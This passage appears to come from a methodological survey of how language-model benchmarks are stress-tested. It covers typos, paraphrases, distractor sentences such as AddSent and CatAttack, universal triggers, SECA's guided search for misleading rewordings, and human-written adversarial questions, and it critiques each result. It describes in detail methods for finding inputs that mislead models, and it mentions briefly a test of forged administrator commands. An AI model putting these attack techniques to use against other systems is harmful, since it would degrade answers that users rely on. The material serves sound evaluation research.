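When the prompt contained no examples, no model except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points on GPT-4o's paraphrases, and two Llama models gained 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may have become robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may make the questions easier. It could do so because it replaces unusual wording with standard wording, or because language models do better on text that a language model wrote.

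The Llama models' gains fit the idea that the paraphrases are easier, since robustness alone would leave scores unchanged. Romanou and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered performance. GPT-5's uniform losses contradict this idea, unless they have another cause. Comparing machine and human paraphrases of the same questions would help settle this. Until then, a small drop on machine paraphrases is weak evidence that a model can handle the many ways people phrase questions.

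### Higher doses and combined changes

Romanou and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B on prompts with increasing numbers of typos or padding characters. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Adding more spaces and line breaks had little effect, with accuracy staying level or fluctuating, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. The number of changes therefore indicates how aggressive a perturbation is only when the kind of change is also specified.

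Combining changes can do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose that typos alone cost a model 5 points and quotation marks alone cost 15. If the effects simply add up, the two together will cost 20. The interaction is whatever is left over:

interaction = drop with both − drop with typos − drop with quotation marks

If the model loses 30 points with both, the interaction is 10 points, and testing each change separately would miss it.

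Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and gave the altered questions to Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did. The changes rarely cancelled each other out. Their order also mattered, probably because the second change is applied to text the first has already altered. For example, if the first change merges "the bridge" into "thebridge", a program that adds typos then processes one word instead of two.

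This experiment covers one model and one benchmark, and Qwen3 8B may not be typical. Quotation marks lowered its score by 16.5 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for Qwen3 32B and 7.2 for the smaller Qwen3 4B. The published validity checks also cover only single changes. People who can read a question with typos or one with its small words missing may be unable to read one with both, so testers should check whether people can answer the combined versions before treating wrong answers as the model's failures.

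### Changes in the ranking of models

People often use benchmarks to decide which model is best. When Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models before and after each single change, the order changed in 63% of cases.

That figure counts even the smallest change in order, such as two nearly tied models swapping places. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, shows how far the models moved. For six models it is

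1 − (sum of squared changes in rank) / 35

If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 2/35, or 0.94. The average correlation for changes to spaces around punctuation was 0.91, so the typical reshuffle was slight. For quotation marks and line breaks it was 0.67 and 0.63, so models often moved several places. Worked examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable, but even then the mildest changes altered about half of them. Some swaps between models with similar scores would probably occur if the same test were run twice, and these figures don't separate those swaps from the effects of the changes.

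### Splitting difficulty from wording

A model's answers vary from question to question because some questions are harder, and from version to version because the wording affects it. Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variation comes from each. Here is an invented example in which 1 is a correct answer and 0 is a wrong one:

| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share correct | Variance within the question |
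|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a share p of the answers is correct, their variance is p(1 − p). The model gets 9 of the 16 versions right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The average of the last column, 0.109, is the part that arises between versions of the same question. The other 0.137 comes from differences in difficulty between questions. In symbols,

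Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

where Y is the result, D is the question and P is the version. The prompt share, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score, is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, whereas difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. They suggest that many models have now learned the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so the remaining differences come from wording. Guessing might also contribute on GPQA, because a model that can't answer a question can easily switch from one guess to another.

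These shares are upper bounds because each version ran only once, so random flips in the model's answers count towards the prompt share. For example, the two wrong answers to Question C might be random, even though they seem to come from the typos and the quotation marks. If the tester had asked the original question four times, the model might also have got it wrong twice, just as some answers flipped between Hu and colleagues' identical runs. Only repeated runs could separate such flips from the effects of changing the prompt.

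The prompt share also depends on how aggressive the test is. Suppose the tester adds a fifth version with so many typos that the model gets all four questions wrong. The variance within questions rises to 0.160 and the total variance to 0.248, which raises the prompt share from 44% to 65%, although the model hasn't changed. Prompt shares are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same perturbations.

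### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering might notice a typo and correct for it. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered Claude's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without step-by-step reasoning, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning reduced the drop from 2.8 points to 2.4, which is statistically detectable but small.

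Both starting scores are much higher than Claude's 78.6% in the main results. This analysis left out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer, and it seems to have pooled all the questions, which gives a big benchmark such as MMLU more weight. If the perturbations caused some of the unreadable answers, leaving them out would understate the damage.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. The perturbations lowered the ratings by about 2 points, and higher-rated reasoning more often led to a correct answer. They conclude that reasoning helps only when the perturbation hasn't damaged it. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer, so it may have given higher ratings to reasoning that pointed towards that answer, despite instructions to ignore correctness.

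### AddSent: a sentence that competes with the answer

Typos test whether a model overreacts to differences that don't matter. A competing sentence tests the opposite weakness, which is ignoring differences that do matter, such as the one between Ostrey and Melbury. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built the classic test of this kind. Their method, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage and leaves the question alone. Applied to "When did Ostrey close its bridge to cars?", it would work roughly like this:

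1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here it might produce "When did Melbury close its bridge to cars?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list covering 26 types. For a year, it might be 1996.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules: "Melbury closed its bridge to cars in 1996."
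4. Have people repair the sentence. Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds a random approved sentence without querying the model.

Jia and Liang tested 16 models on 1,000 questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, and the individual models' scores average 46.6 under AddOneSent. So about 29 of the 39 points came from the competing sentence itself, and the other 10 from choosing the worst of up to five versions. When Jia and Liang let a program search for any ten words to add, grammatical or not, average F1 for four models fell to 6.7.

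People had much less trouble. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent and to 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect, because AddSent picks the worst result from several attempts and people make occasional mistakes even on unaltered passages. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that fooled one model and found only one that could be read as answering the question.

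The models did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, which removes much of the overlap between the added sentence and a short question. Changing one name in a long question leaves most of the overlap in place.

Training on passages with such sentences added raised one model's F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

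### Later work on irrelevant and misleading text

Phrases that add no information to a question can lower a model's accuracy by very different amounts. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added such phrases to questions for a model that answers by choosing operations like "next", "last" and "min". Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% when the phrases contained words that the model linked to these operations, such as "not" and "same", but only to 27.1% when they did not.

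*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) looked for fixed strings of words that would push a model towards a chosen answer whatever the passage said. The strings succeeded nearly half the time on "who", "when" and "where" questions for one SQuAD model, and they worked to some extent on models with different designs.

A modern version of this idea targets models that reason step by step. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) presents CatAttack, which looks for short, irrelevant sentences that mislead such models when added to any maths problem. GPT-4o writes candidate sentences, a cheaper model (DeepSeek V3) tries the problems, and a judge model checks the results (The Decoder, *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*). CatAttack then tries the most effective sentences on stronger models such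 as DeepSeek R1.

The abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that these sentences raised the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%, and that a single remark about cats sleeping most of their lives more than doubled it. These are relative increases, so most answers can still be correct. For example, a model that normally got 2% of the problems wrong would get 8% wrong after a 300% increase.

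The cat sentence has nothing in common with a maths problem, so it doesn't compete with the answer the way a sentence about Melbury's bridge does. But distractors usually do more harm when they resemble the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped irrelevant texts by their similarity to the question and found that more similar ones lowered accuracy and made models reason for longer, but longer distractors didn't lengthen the output. This suggests that the extra reasoning goes to text wrongly treated as useful. However, the comparison mixes random documents, old chat messages and deliberately chosen distractors, so some of the effect may come from the kind of text rather than its similarity.

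*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured how the effect of competing text depends on its amount. It tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions accompanied by irrelevant passages, and varied the total length and the share of "hard" distractors, which are more misleading. The rest of the irrelevant text consisted of easy distractors. The table shows part of the results on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, with length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

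| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 75.0 | 66.0 |
| 80% | 84.0 | 71.5 | 62.5 |

Making the text 32 times as long lowered the score by only 2 points when all the distractors were easy. At the greatest length, replacing a tenth of them with hard ones lowered the score by another 14.5 points, and replacing a further 70% lowered it by only 10 more. A small amount of competing text in a long document can thus cause most of the drop.

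The amount of hard text may matter more than its share. About 12,800 tokens of it fill 80% of a 16,000-token text, 40% of a 32,000-token text, 20% of a 64,000-token text or 10% of a 128,000-token text. The model's accuracy in these four conditions was 78.0, 75.0, 76.5 and 72.5, a narrow range given how much the shares differ. The scores are in steps of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 questions, so differences of 2 or 3 points are not reliable.

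A tester who adds text also needs to distinguish irrelevant information from false information. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) measures their effects separately, using questions about companies and models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its distraction rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant text is added. This is like an attack success rate with a search budget of one. The rate doesn't count wrong answers that become right, so random flips alone will make it greater than zero. In the Ostrey passage, "Melbury closed its bridge to cars in 1996" is irrelevant, while "Ostrey closed its bridge to cars in 1996" contradicts the passage, so adding the second sentence is not a valid perturbation.

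In a multiple-choice question, the competing content can be one of the options. *LANTERN* replaced single options in questions for small open models. Changing a wrong option to "None of these" slightly raised accuracy on most benchmarks, while changing one to "All of the above" generally lowered it on MMLU. The largest losses came from replacing the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct answer. If "None of these" replaces 2004 in the Ostrey question, the model can no longer just recognise the right year and has to reject 1931, 1958 and 1987. Part of the loss therefore comes from the harder task rather than from sensitivity to wording.

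### Graded levels of severity

Testing a perturbation at several levels of severity shows how a model's performance changes as the perturbation gets stronger, which a test at one level can't show. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines five levels of severity for each kind of change. The study starts from 100 GSM8K problems and applies six kinds of change that should preserve the answer: paraphrases, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra on-topic material and conflicting instructions. A seventh kind makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to say so.

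A language model wrote 5,673 candidates, and automatic checks, some by LLM judges, admitted 4,473. Golsefid then assigned levels based on what the generator had produced rather than what was requested. If a request for a level-3 paraphrase yielded a mild one, the paraphrase went into level 2. A curve plotted against requested levels could look flat simply because the generator had not followed the requests.

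For most of the families, the level depends on the share of the text that changed:

score = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of characters that match, in order, between the two versions, and T is their combined length. If a tester adds m characters to an original of n characters and changes nothing else, the score is m / (2n + m). Doubling the length gives a score of one third. A sentence about Melbury's bridge would get the same score as an equally long one about Melbury's market. For irrelevant sentences, these levels measure how much text was added, not how strongly it competes with the answer.

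Golsefid summarises each curve by its Collapse Point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. For example, GPT-4o mini started at 89.3%, so its Collapse Point is the first level where it scores below 71.4%. Measuring against each model's starting score makes it possible to compare strong and weak models.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
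|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Typing noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Extra on-topic material | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

GPT-4o mini handles typing noise but fails at even the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4 mini, a weaker model overall, does the reverse. An average over all the perturbations would hide this difference. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a model that drops to 81% of its starting score at every level never counts as collapsing. Each level of a family also has only about 100 to 160 tests on average, so a Collapse Point could easily shift by a level.

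A second summary, Stability, gives more weight to heavily altered problems. It adds up the scores of the problems a model solves and divides by the sum of all the scores. Suppose a model solves a problem with a score of 0.1 and fails one with a score of 0.4. Its accuracy is 50%, but its Stability is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. On irrelevant sentences, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had Stability of about 97% and 95%, almost the same as their accuracy on the originals. CatAttack's irrelevant sentences did more damage, but they had been selected for their effect on a model, so the two results are compatible.

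In Golsefid's results across all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 89% to 41%. But most of the sudden drop at level 5 came from the unanswerable problems, whose levels are different categories rather than increasing amounts of one change. Level 1 leaves out essential information, for example, and level 5 rests on an impossible premise. Given an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini responded appropriately only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise usually carried out the arithmetic. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that accuracy collapses when a tester applies more of a change that preserves the answer.

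The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a forged command from an administrator, and they come after a problem whose gold answer stays the same. Golsefid's scoring marks a model wrong if it obeys the command, even though the model may have understood the problem and treated the command as a genuine request.

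## Searching for failures while keeping the text natural

Suppose a model answers the Ostrey question correctly in 99 of every 100 fluent rewordings. A tester who tries ten of them at random will probably see ten correct answers. If a share q of the rewordings makes the model err, the chance that n random ones include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of finding a failure (q = 1%), ten tries find at least one about 10% of the time, and 100 tries about 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 300 tries. Stronger models have a smaller q, so random sampling needs more tries to find their failures.

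Attacks such as TextFooler search for failures efficiently but often make the text unnatural. Testers have three main ways to search while keeping the text fluent. The weakest is to try a fixed list of paraphrases and report the worst result. The second is to have a program use the model's output to decide which rewordings to develop further, and the third is to have people write questions while watching how the model answers.

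### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested seven models on a fixed list of paraphrases. They took a varied set of requests to chatbots, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected by hand any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Each model answered the original request and all ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply against its own reply to the same request. The score is the estimated percentage chance that the model's reply was better, so 50 means the two were equally good.

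| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

The "worst" column shows the average score when each request uses its lowest-scoring wording. Llama 2 70B therefore ranges from slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo to far worse, depending on which of eleven fluent wordings it gets. These are general requests rather than questions with gold answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to question answering.

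Cao and colleagues tried and failed to predict which wording of a request would be worst. Perplexity had no consistent relation to the score, and a small network trained on Llama 2 7B's internal states did little better than chance. When they showed Llama 2 70B the best and worst wordings and asked which would help it more, it chose correctly 58.9% of the time. The other three models they asked were right about half the time.

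The ranking of wordings from best to worst also varied between models. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, and it averaged 0.24 across the seven models. Seven random rankings would average 1/7, or 0.14, so even 0.24 overstates the agreement. The two Gemma models' higher value of 0.55 is also close to chance, because two random rankings would average 0.50. The wordings that mislead one model are therefore a poor guide to those that will mislead another.

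Random variation could also explain these results. If the quality of a model's replies or the judge's scoring varies between runs, the worst of eleven scores will be low even if the wording has no effect. Such low scores would be unpredictable and would not tend to fall on the same wordings across models. Scoring several replies to each wording would show how much of the gap is random.

The worst score also falls as more wordings are tested. For Llama 2 70B, it averaged 29.2 with one wording, 21.0 with two, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the decline levels off, but going from ten wordings to eleven still lowered the worst score by more than 5%. Eleven wordings give a rough idea of how much a model's performance varies, but they don't establish the worst case.

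### How SECA searches

A fixed list makes no use of what the tester learns along the way. SECA, the attack with the five-condition equivalence check, develops whichever rewordings bring the model closest to a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues state its objective as an optimisation problem:

maximise log P(y* | x), where x is equivalent to x₀ and a language model wrote x

Here x₀ is the original multiple-choice question, x is a rewording, and y* is the letter of the wrong option to which the target model assigns the highest probability. The example below shows the search on the Ostrey question, where option B is 1958 and option D is 2004. The probabilities are invented.

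1. Start with three copies of the original question. The target model gives B a probability of 2%.

2. Propose rewordings. GPT-4.1 nano writes three for each copy, nine in all. To stop them from coming out alike, the program varies the instruction at random, asking for a "nuanced" restatement one time and a "linguistically rich" paraphrase the next.

3. Score them. The target model reads each rewording, and the program discards any that does not raise the probability of B above the best so far. Suppose "In which year did the town bar cars from the bridge?" gets 5%, "In what year did the municipality end automobile access to the bridge?" gets 9%, and "In what year did the municipality last restore the bridge?" gets 60%.

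4. Check equivalence. GPT-4.1 mini compares each survivor with the original question. It should reject the one about restoring the bridge, which misled the model only by asking about something else.

5. Keep the best three of the old and new candidates, and return to step 2. The search stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if the probability of B passes a set threshold.

Scoring comes before checking because the checking model costs more to run.

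Each rewording starts from an earlier one, but the checker always compares it with the original, which should stop small changes of meaning from adding up. This doesn't always work. One published search turned "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" into "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The word "wild" became "ancient" and then "historical", which has a different meaning.

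Like TextFooler, SECA can get stuck. A new rewording has to be more misleading than the best one so far, so the search can't accept a slightly less misleading question on the way to a much more misleading one.

### What SECA found

Liang and colleagues tested seven models on 347 MMLU questions from 16 subjects. They kept only questions for which all seven models gave the correct letter the highest probability. The questions were therefore fairly easy for these models, and the results can't be converted into an accuracy on MMLU as a whole.

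The prompt required the model to give the letter of its answer first and then explain its choice. An attack succeeded if the letter was wrong and GPT-4.1 judged that the explanation contained a false statement or misrepresented the question. GPT-4.1 agreed with one human annotator on 88% of the explanations they both judged.

In the main results, an attack counts as successful if it works at least once in 30 trials. The models' output was partly random, so they sometimes answered even the original questions incorrectly. The table averages the published results over the 16 subjects, giving each subject equal weight.

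| Target model | Original, 1 trial | Original, 30 trials | SECA, 1 trial | SECA, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 47% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | under 1% | 11% | 6% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | under 1% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | under 1% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |

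The highest success rates come partly from asking each question 30 times. Llama 3.2 3B failed at least once on nearly half of the original questions, so the 81% success rate overstates the effect of rewording. In the single-trial columns, which are closer to what a user would experience, SECA raised the failure rate from 4% to 23%.

GPT-4o mini failed on fewer questions but more consistently. The rewordings' success rate against it rose only from 18% with one trial to 28% with thirty, so a rewording that misled it at all usually did so on most attempts. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test on the first 30% of the questions, where the rate rose from 29% to 34%. Random variation can't explain these failures, since GPT-4 failed in only about 1% of single trials with the original wording.

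Success rates also varied by subject. Across 30 trials, the rate for GPT-4o mini was 46% for clinical knowledge and 7% for international law. Liang and colleagues suggest that questions requiring mostly recall are harder to attack than those requiring reasoning. These figures are rough because each subject had only about 22 questions.

They compared SECA with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that adds nonsense strings to a prompt. On 218 of the questions and three open models, GCG succeeded between 0.6% and 9.9% of the time. The unaltered questions succeeded far more often, so beating GCG proves little. A better comparison would be to generate as many rewordings as SECA does, but without feedback, and keep the most misleading one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of SECA's success comes from guided search and how much from trying many paraphrases.

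The final rewordings were longer than the originals in most subjects and used a more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues conclude that wordy, varied questions are more likely to make models err. But they compared the final rewordings with the originals, not with the rewordings the search discarded. The instructions asked for "expressive" and "sophisticated" language, so the discarded rewordings were probably wordy too. Wordiness may therefore not have affected which ones succeeded.

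### How natural the rewordings are

Liang and colleagues describe SECA's attacks as realistic, which depends partly on the questions being coherent. During the search, they assume coherence because a language model writes the questions. They measured it afterwards as the amount by which perplexity exceeds 60 under GPT-2, an older language model. The average excess was 0.3 to 1.1 for SECA, 1.1 for the original questions, and 308 to 1,255 for GCG. They joined all the questions into one text before measuring, so a few garbled ones could go unnoticed. But current language models seldom write garbled questions, so the assumption is probably safe.

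It is less certain that the rewordings are equivalent to the original questions. As described earlier, two people rejected 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checking model accepted. If the same shares applied to the successful attacks on GPT-4.1 nano, its 30-trial rate would fall from 35% to between 23% and 27%, still far above the 5% for the original questions.

The weakest part of the claim is that people would write such questions. Liang and colleagues did not compare the rewordings with a log of real questions or ask anyone whether they looked natural. One rewording is a request for "the ancient plant species recognized as the progenitor of contemporary corn". Someone who wanted to know would more likely type "what did corn come from". Real queries to the Danish encyclopedia were about that length. SECA's rewordings are fluent, but they may not occur naturally or be representative.

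The models tested also limit the conclusion, because they are small or old by current standards and none of them reasons before answering. In the published example, a model reads the multiple-choice question "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" and picks 8. It then has to justify that choice, so its explanation correctly divides 24 by 2 but adds more steps until it reaches 8. A model that did the division before answering might well have picked 12.

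Extending SECA to reasoning models is difficult because the search needs the probability of a particular letter at a particular place in the reply. A reasoning model first writes a text of unpredictable length, so the letter's position isn't known in advance. Some commercial services also don't provide probabilities. A tester could estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but a wrong answer with a probability of 2% appears only once in 50 replies on average.

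### Choosing a search budget

SECA's settings allow 3 × 3 × 30, or 270, rewordings per question. For 347 questions, that is up to 93,690 rewordings for each target model, compared with 3,817 at the eleven wordings per question that Cao and colleagues used. Liang and colleagues report that an attack takes about two minutes per question, so the full set takes roughly 12 hours. Estimating each probability from 50 replies instead would take almost 4.7 million replies.

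Most testers have to choose between searching deeply on a few questions and lightly on many. To find out whether any ordinary wording makes a medical assistant give a dangerous dose, a deep search on a few dosing questions makes sense. To learn how often wording affects answers in general, it is better to spend the same money on more questions.

Plotting the worst result against the number of versions tried, as Cao and colleagues did, can help show whether a search was deep enough. If the curve is still falling, trying more versions would find worse failures. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a search that accepts only improvements levels off when it is stuck as well as when no worse failures remain. SECA's progress levelled off within 30 rounds for most models, and restarting from several different wordings would help to show which explanation applies.

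The budget also has to cover human review. A success rate of 35% on 347 questions leaves about 120 rewordings for people to check. To compare models, a tester should give each one the same budget and its own search, because wordings that cause errors in one model often don't cause them in another.

### People writing questions against a model

People can draw on knowledge and tricks that a paraphrasing program lacks. In the usual set-up, a person reads a passage, writes a question, marks the answer and immediately sees the model's reply. Because these questions are written from scratch, there is no original version to compare them with.

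In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 36,000 questions that people wrote about SQuAD passages to make a model answer wrongly. A third were written against each of three models: BiDAF, an older design, and the stronger BERT and RoBERTa. A question went into the dataset only if the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or lower against the person's answer. Workers succeeded with 59.4% of their questions against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. They earned $2 for up to five successful questions, which took about 12 minutes against BERT.

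Three other people then tried to answer each question in the test sets. At least one of them matched the recorded answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. Writers facing stronger models thus wrote questions that people also found harder. The researchers discarded the questions for which nobody matched the recorded answer, though some may have been valid but hard.

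The next table gives F1 scores for fresh copies of the models, which Bartolo and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on all three sets. The last row gives the score for one person's answers to each question.

| | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
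| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa outscores BERT by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, but scores slightly lower than BERT on those written against RoBERTa. Testing with only one of these sets would therefore penalise the model it was written against. The sets also expose shared weaknesses, since RoBERTa scores only half as high on the questions written against BERT as on ordinary ones.

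Some of the failures are specific to a single training run. The writers had to beat one copy of BERT, so that copy got none of their questions exactly right. Other copies, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, got about 19% exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as opponents, which should reduce this effect.

Writing against a model also changes what people ask about, as Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages, wrote five questions for each and earned a base pay of $0.75 per passage. Workers trying to fool a model earned an extra $0.15 for each question that did.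 In total, 741 people wrote over 150,000 questions.

People were randomly assigned to write questions with or without a model to write against, so the differences between the groups' questions must come from the set-up. The table counts the first words of questions in three matched sets of 1,130. The middle column is a random sample of all the questions people wrote against BERT, whether or not BERT answered them correctly.

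| First word | No model | Written against BERT | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so people who noticed this stopped asking for them. In samples of 100 questions, 7 needed reasoning about numbers when people wrote with no model, compared with 18 when they wrote against BERT. There was no such rise against ELECTRA, so the mix of questions depended on which model people wrote against.

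This makes the questions less representative, even when each one is fluent and valid, and it also affects training. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT did significantly worse on 9 of 12 other benchmarks when trained on questions written to fool it than when trained on the same number of ordinary questions. But models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets, including those from Bartolo and colleagues.

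Both studies used models that are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the incentive they describe doesn't depend on the model, since anyone rewarded for each failure will keep returning to whatever worked last time.

### Questions that are hard for models and easy for people

A question that fools a model is only good evidence of a weakness if people can answer it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure of this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person or model from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that someone answers correctly is

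p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled answerers from unskilled ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. On a badly worded question, skill makes no difference, so γ is close to 0 and everyone has about a 50% chance.

AdvScore combines three quantities:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

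The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above their own group's average. The discount δ measures how much the predicted probabilities differ among the most skilled people, and κ is a bonus for questions with a high γ.

As an invented example, suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 and a γ of 1, skilled people have a skill of 1.5, and skilled models have a skill of 0.5. People then have a 62% chance of answering correctly and models have a 38% chance, so μ is 0.24. The bonus κ is 0.63, and with a δ of 0.1, AdvScore is about 0.36. If the two skills were swapped, the score would be negative because the question would be harder for people than for models.

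Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from people and from ten models, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

| Dataset | Margin μ | Bonus κ | Discount δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, their own set | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, quiz questions | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2, fact-checking | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step questions | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

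Researchers built all four adversarial datasets to be difficult for models, but by 2024 two of them were easier for skilled models than for skilled people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 and then fell sharply. A low model score on an old adversarial dataset may therefore reveal little about what is difficult for newer models, and testers need to collect new answers from both people and models to find out what is.

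AdvQA's first place is weaker evidence than it looks. Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to reward AdvQA's question writers, so they should have expected a high score on the same measure. The paper's counts of human responses are also inconsistent, with 9,347 given as the total but 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

The discount for ambiguity doesn't work quite as intended either. It depends on predicted probabilities, which differ between experts only when skill affects the answer. An ambiguous question with a γ near 0 gives every expert the same 50% chance, so its δ is close to 0 and it gets no discount. It still scores poorly because people and models also have the same 50% chance, which brings the margin close to 0. A clear question that only the best experts can answer may get a larger discount than an ambiguous one. This matters little because the highest average δ in the four datasets was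 0.11, which changes a score by about 10%.

Comparing human and model accuracy on altered questions would help show whether models fail because the rewording is faulty. If people who saw only SECA's rewordings answered them well and the models did badly, the rewordings would probably not be at fault.

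## What a robustness score means once naturalness is required

Requiring altered questions to be natural removes some of them from a test. If the model got some of the removed questions wrong, its score may rise even though the model hasn't changed. For example, when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%. Such a change can mean different things, depending on the kind of score and what the new rule removed.

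### Three scores as formulas

Suppose a test has m questions. Let S be the constraint set of a question, and let c(x) be 1 if the model answers version x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each sum below runs over the m questions:

average-case accuracy = (1/m) × Σ (mean of c(x) when x comes from a stated distribution over S)

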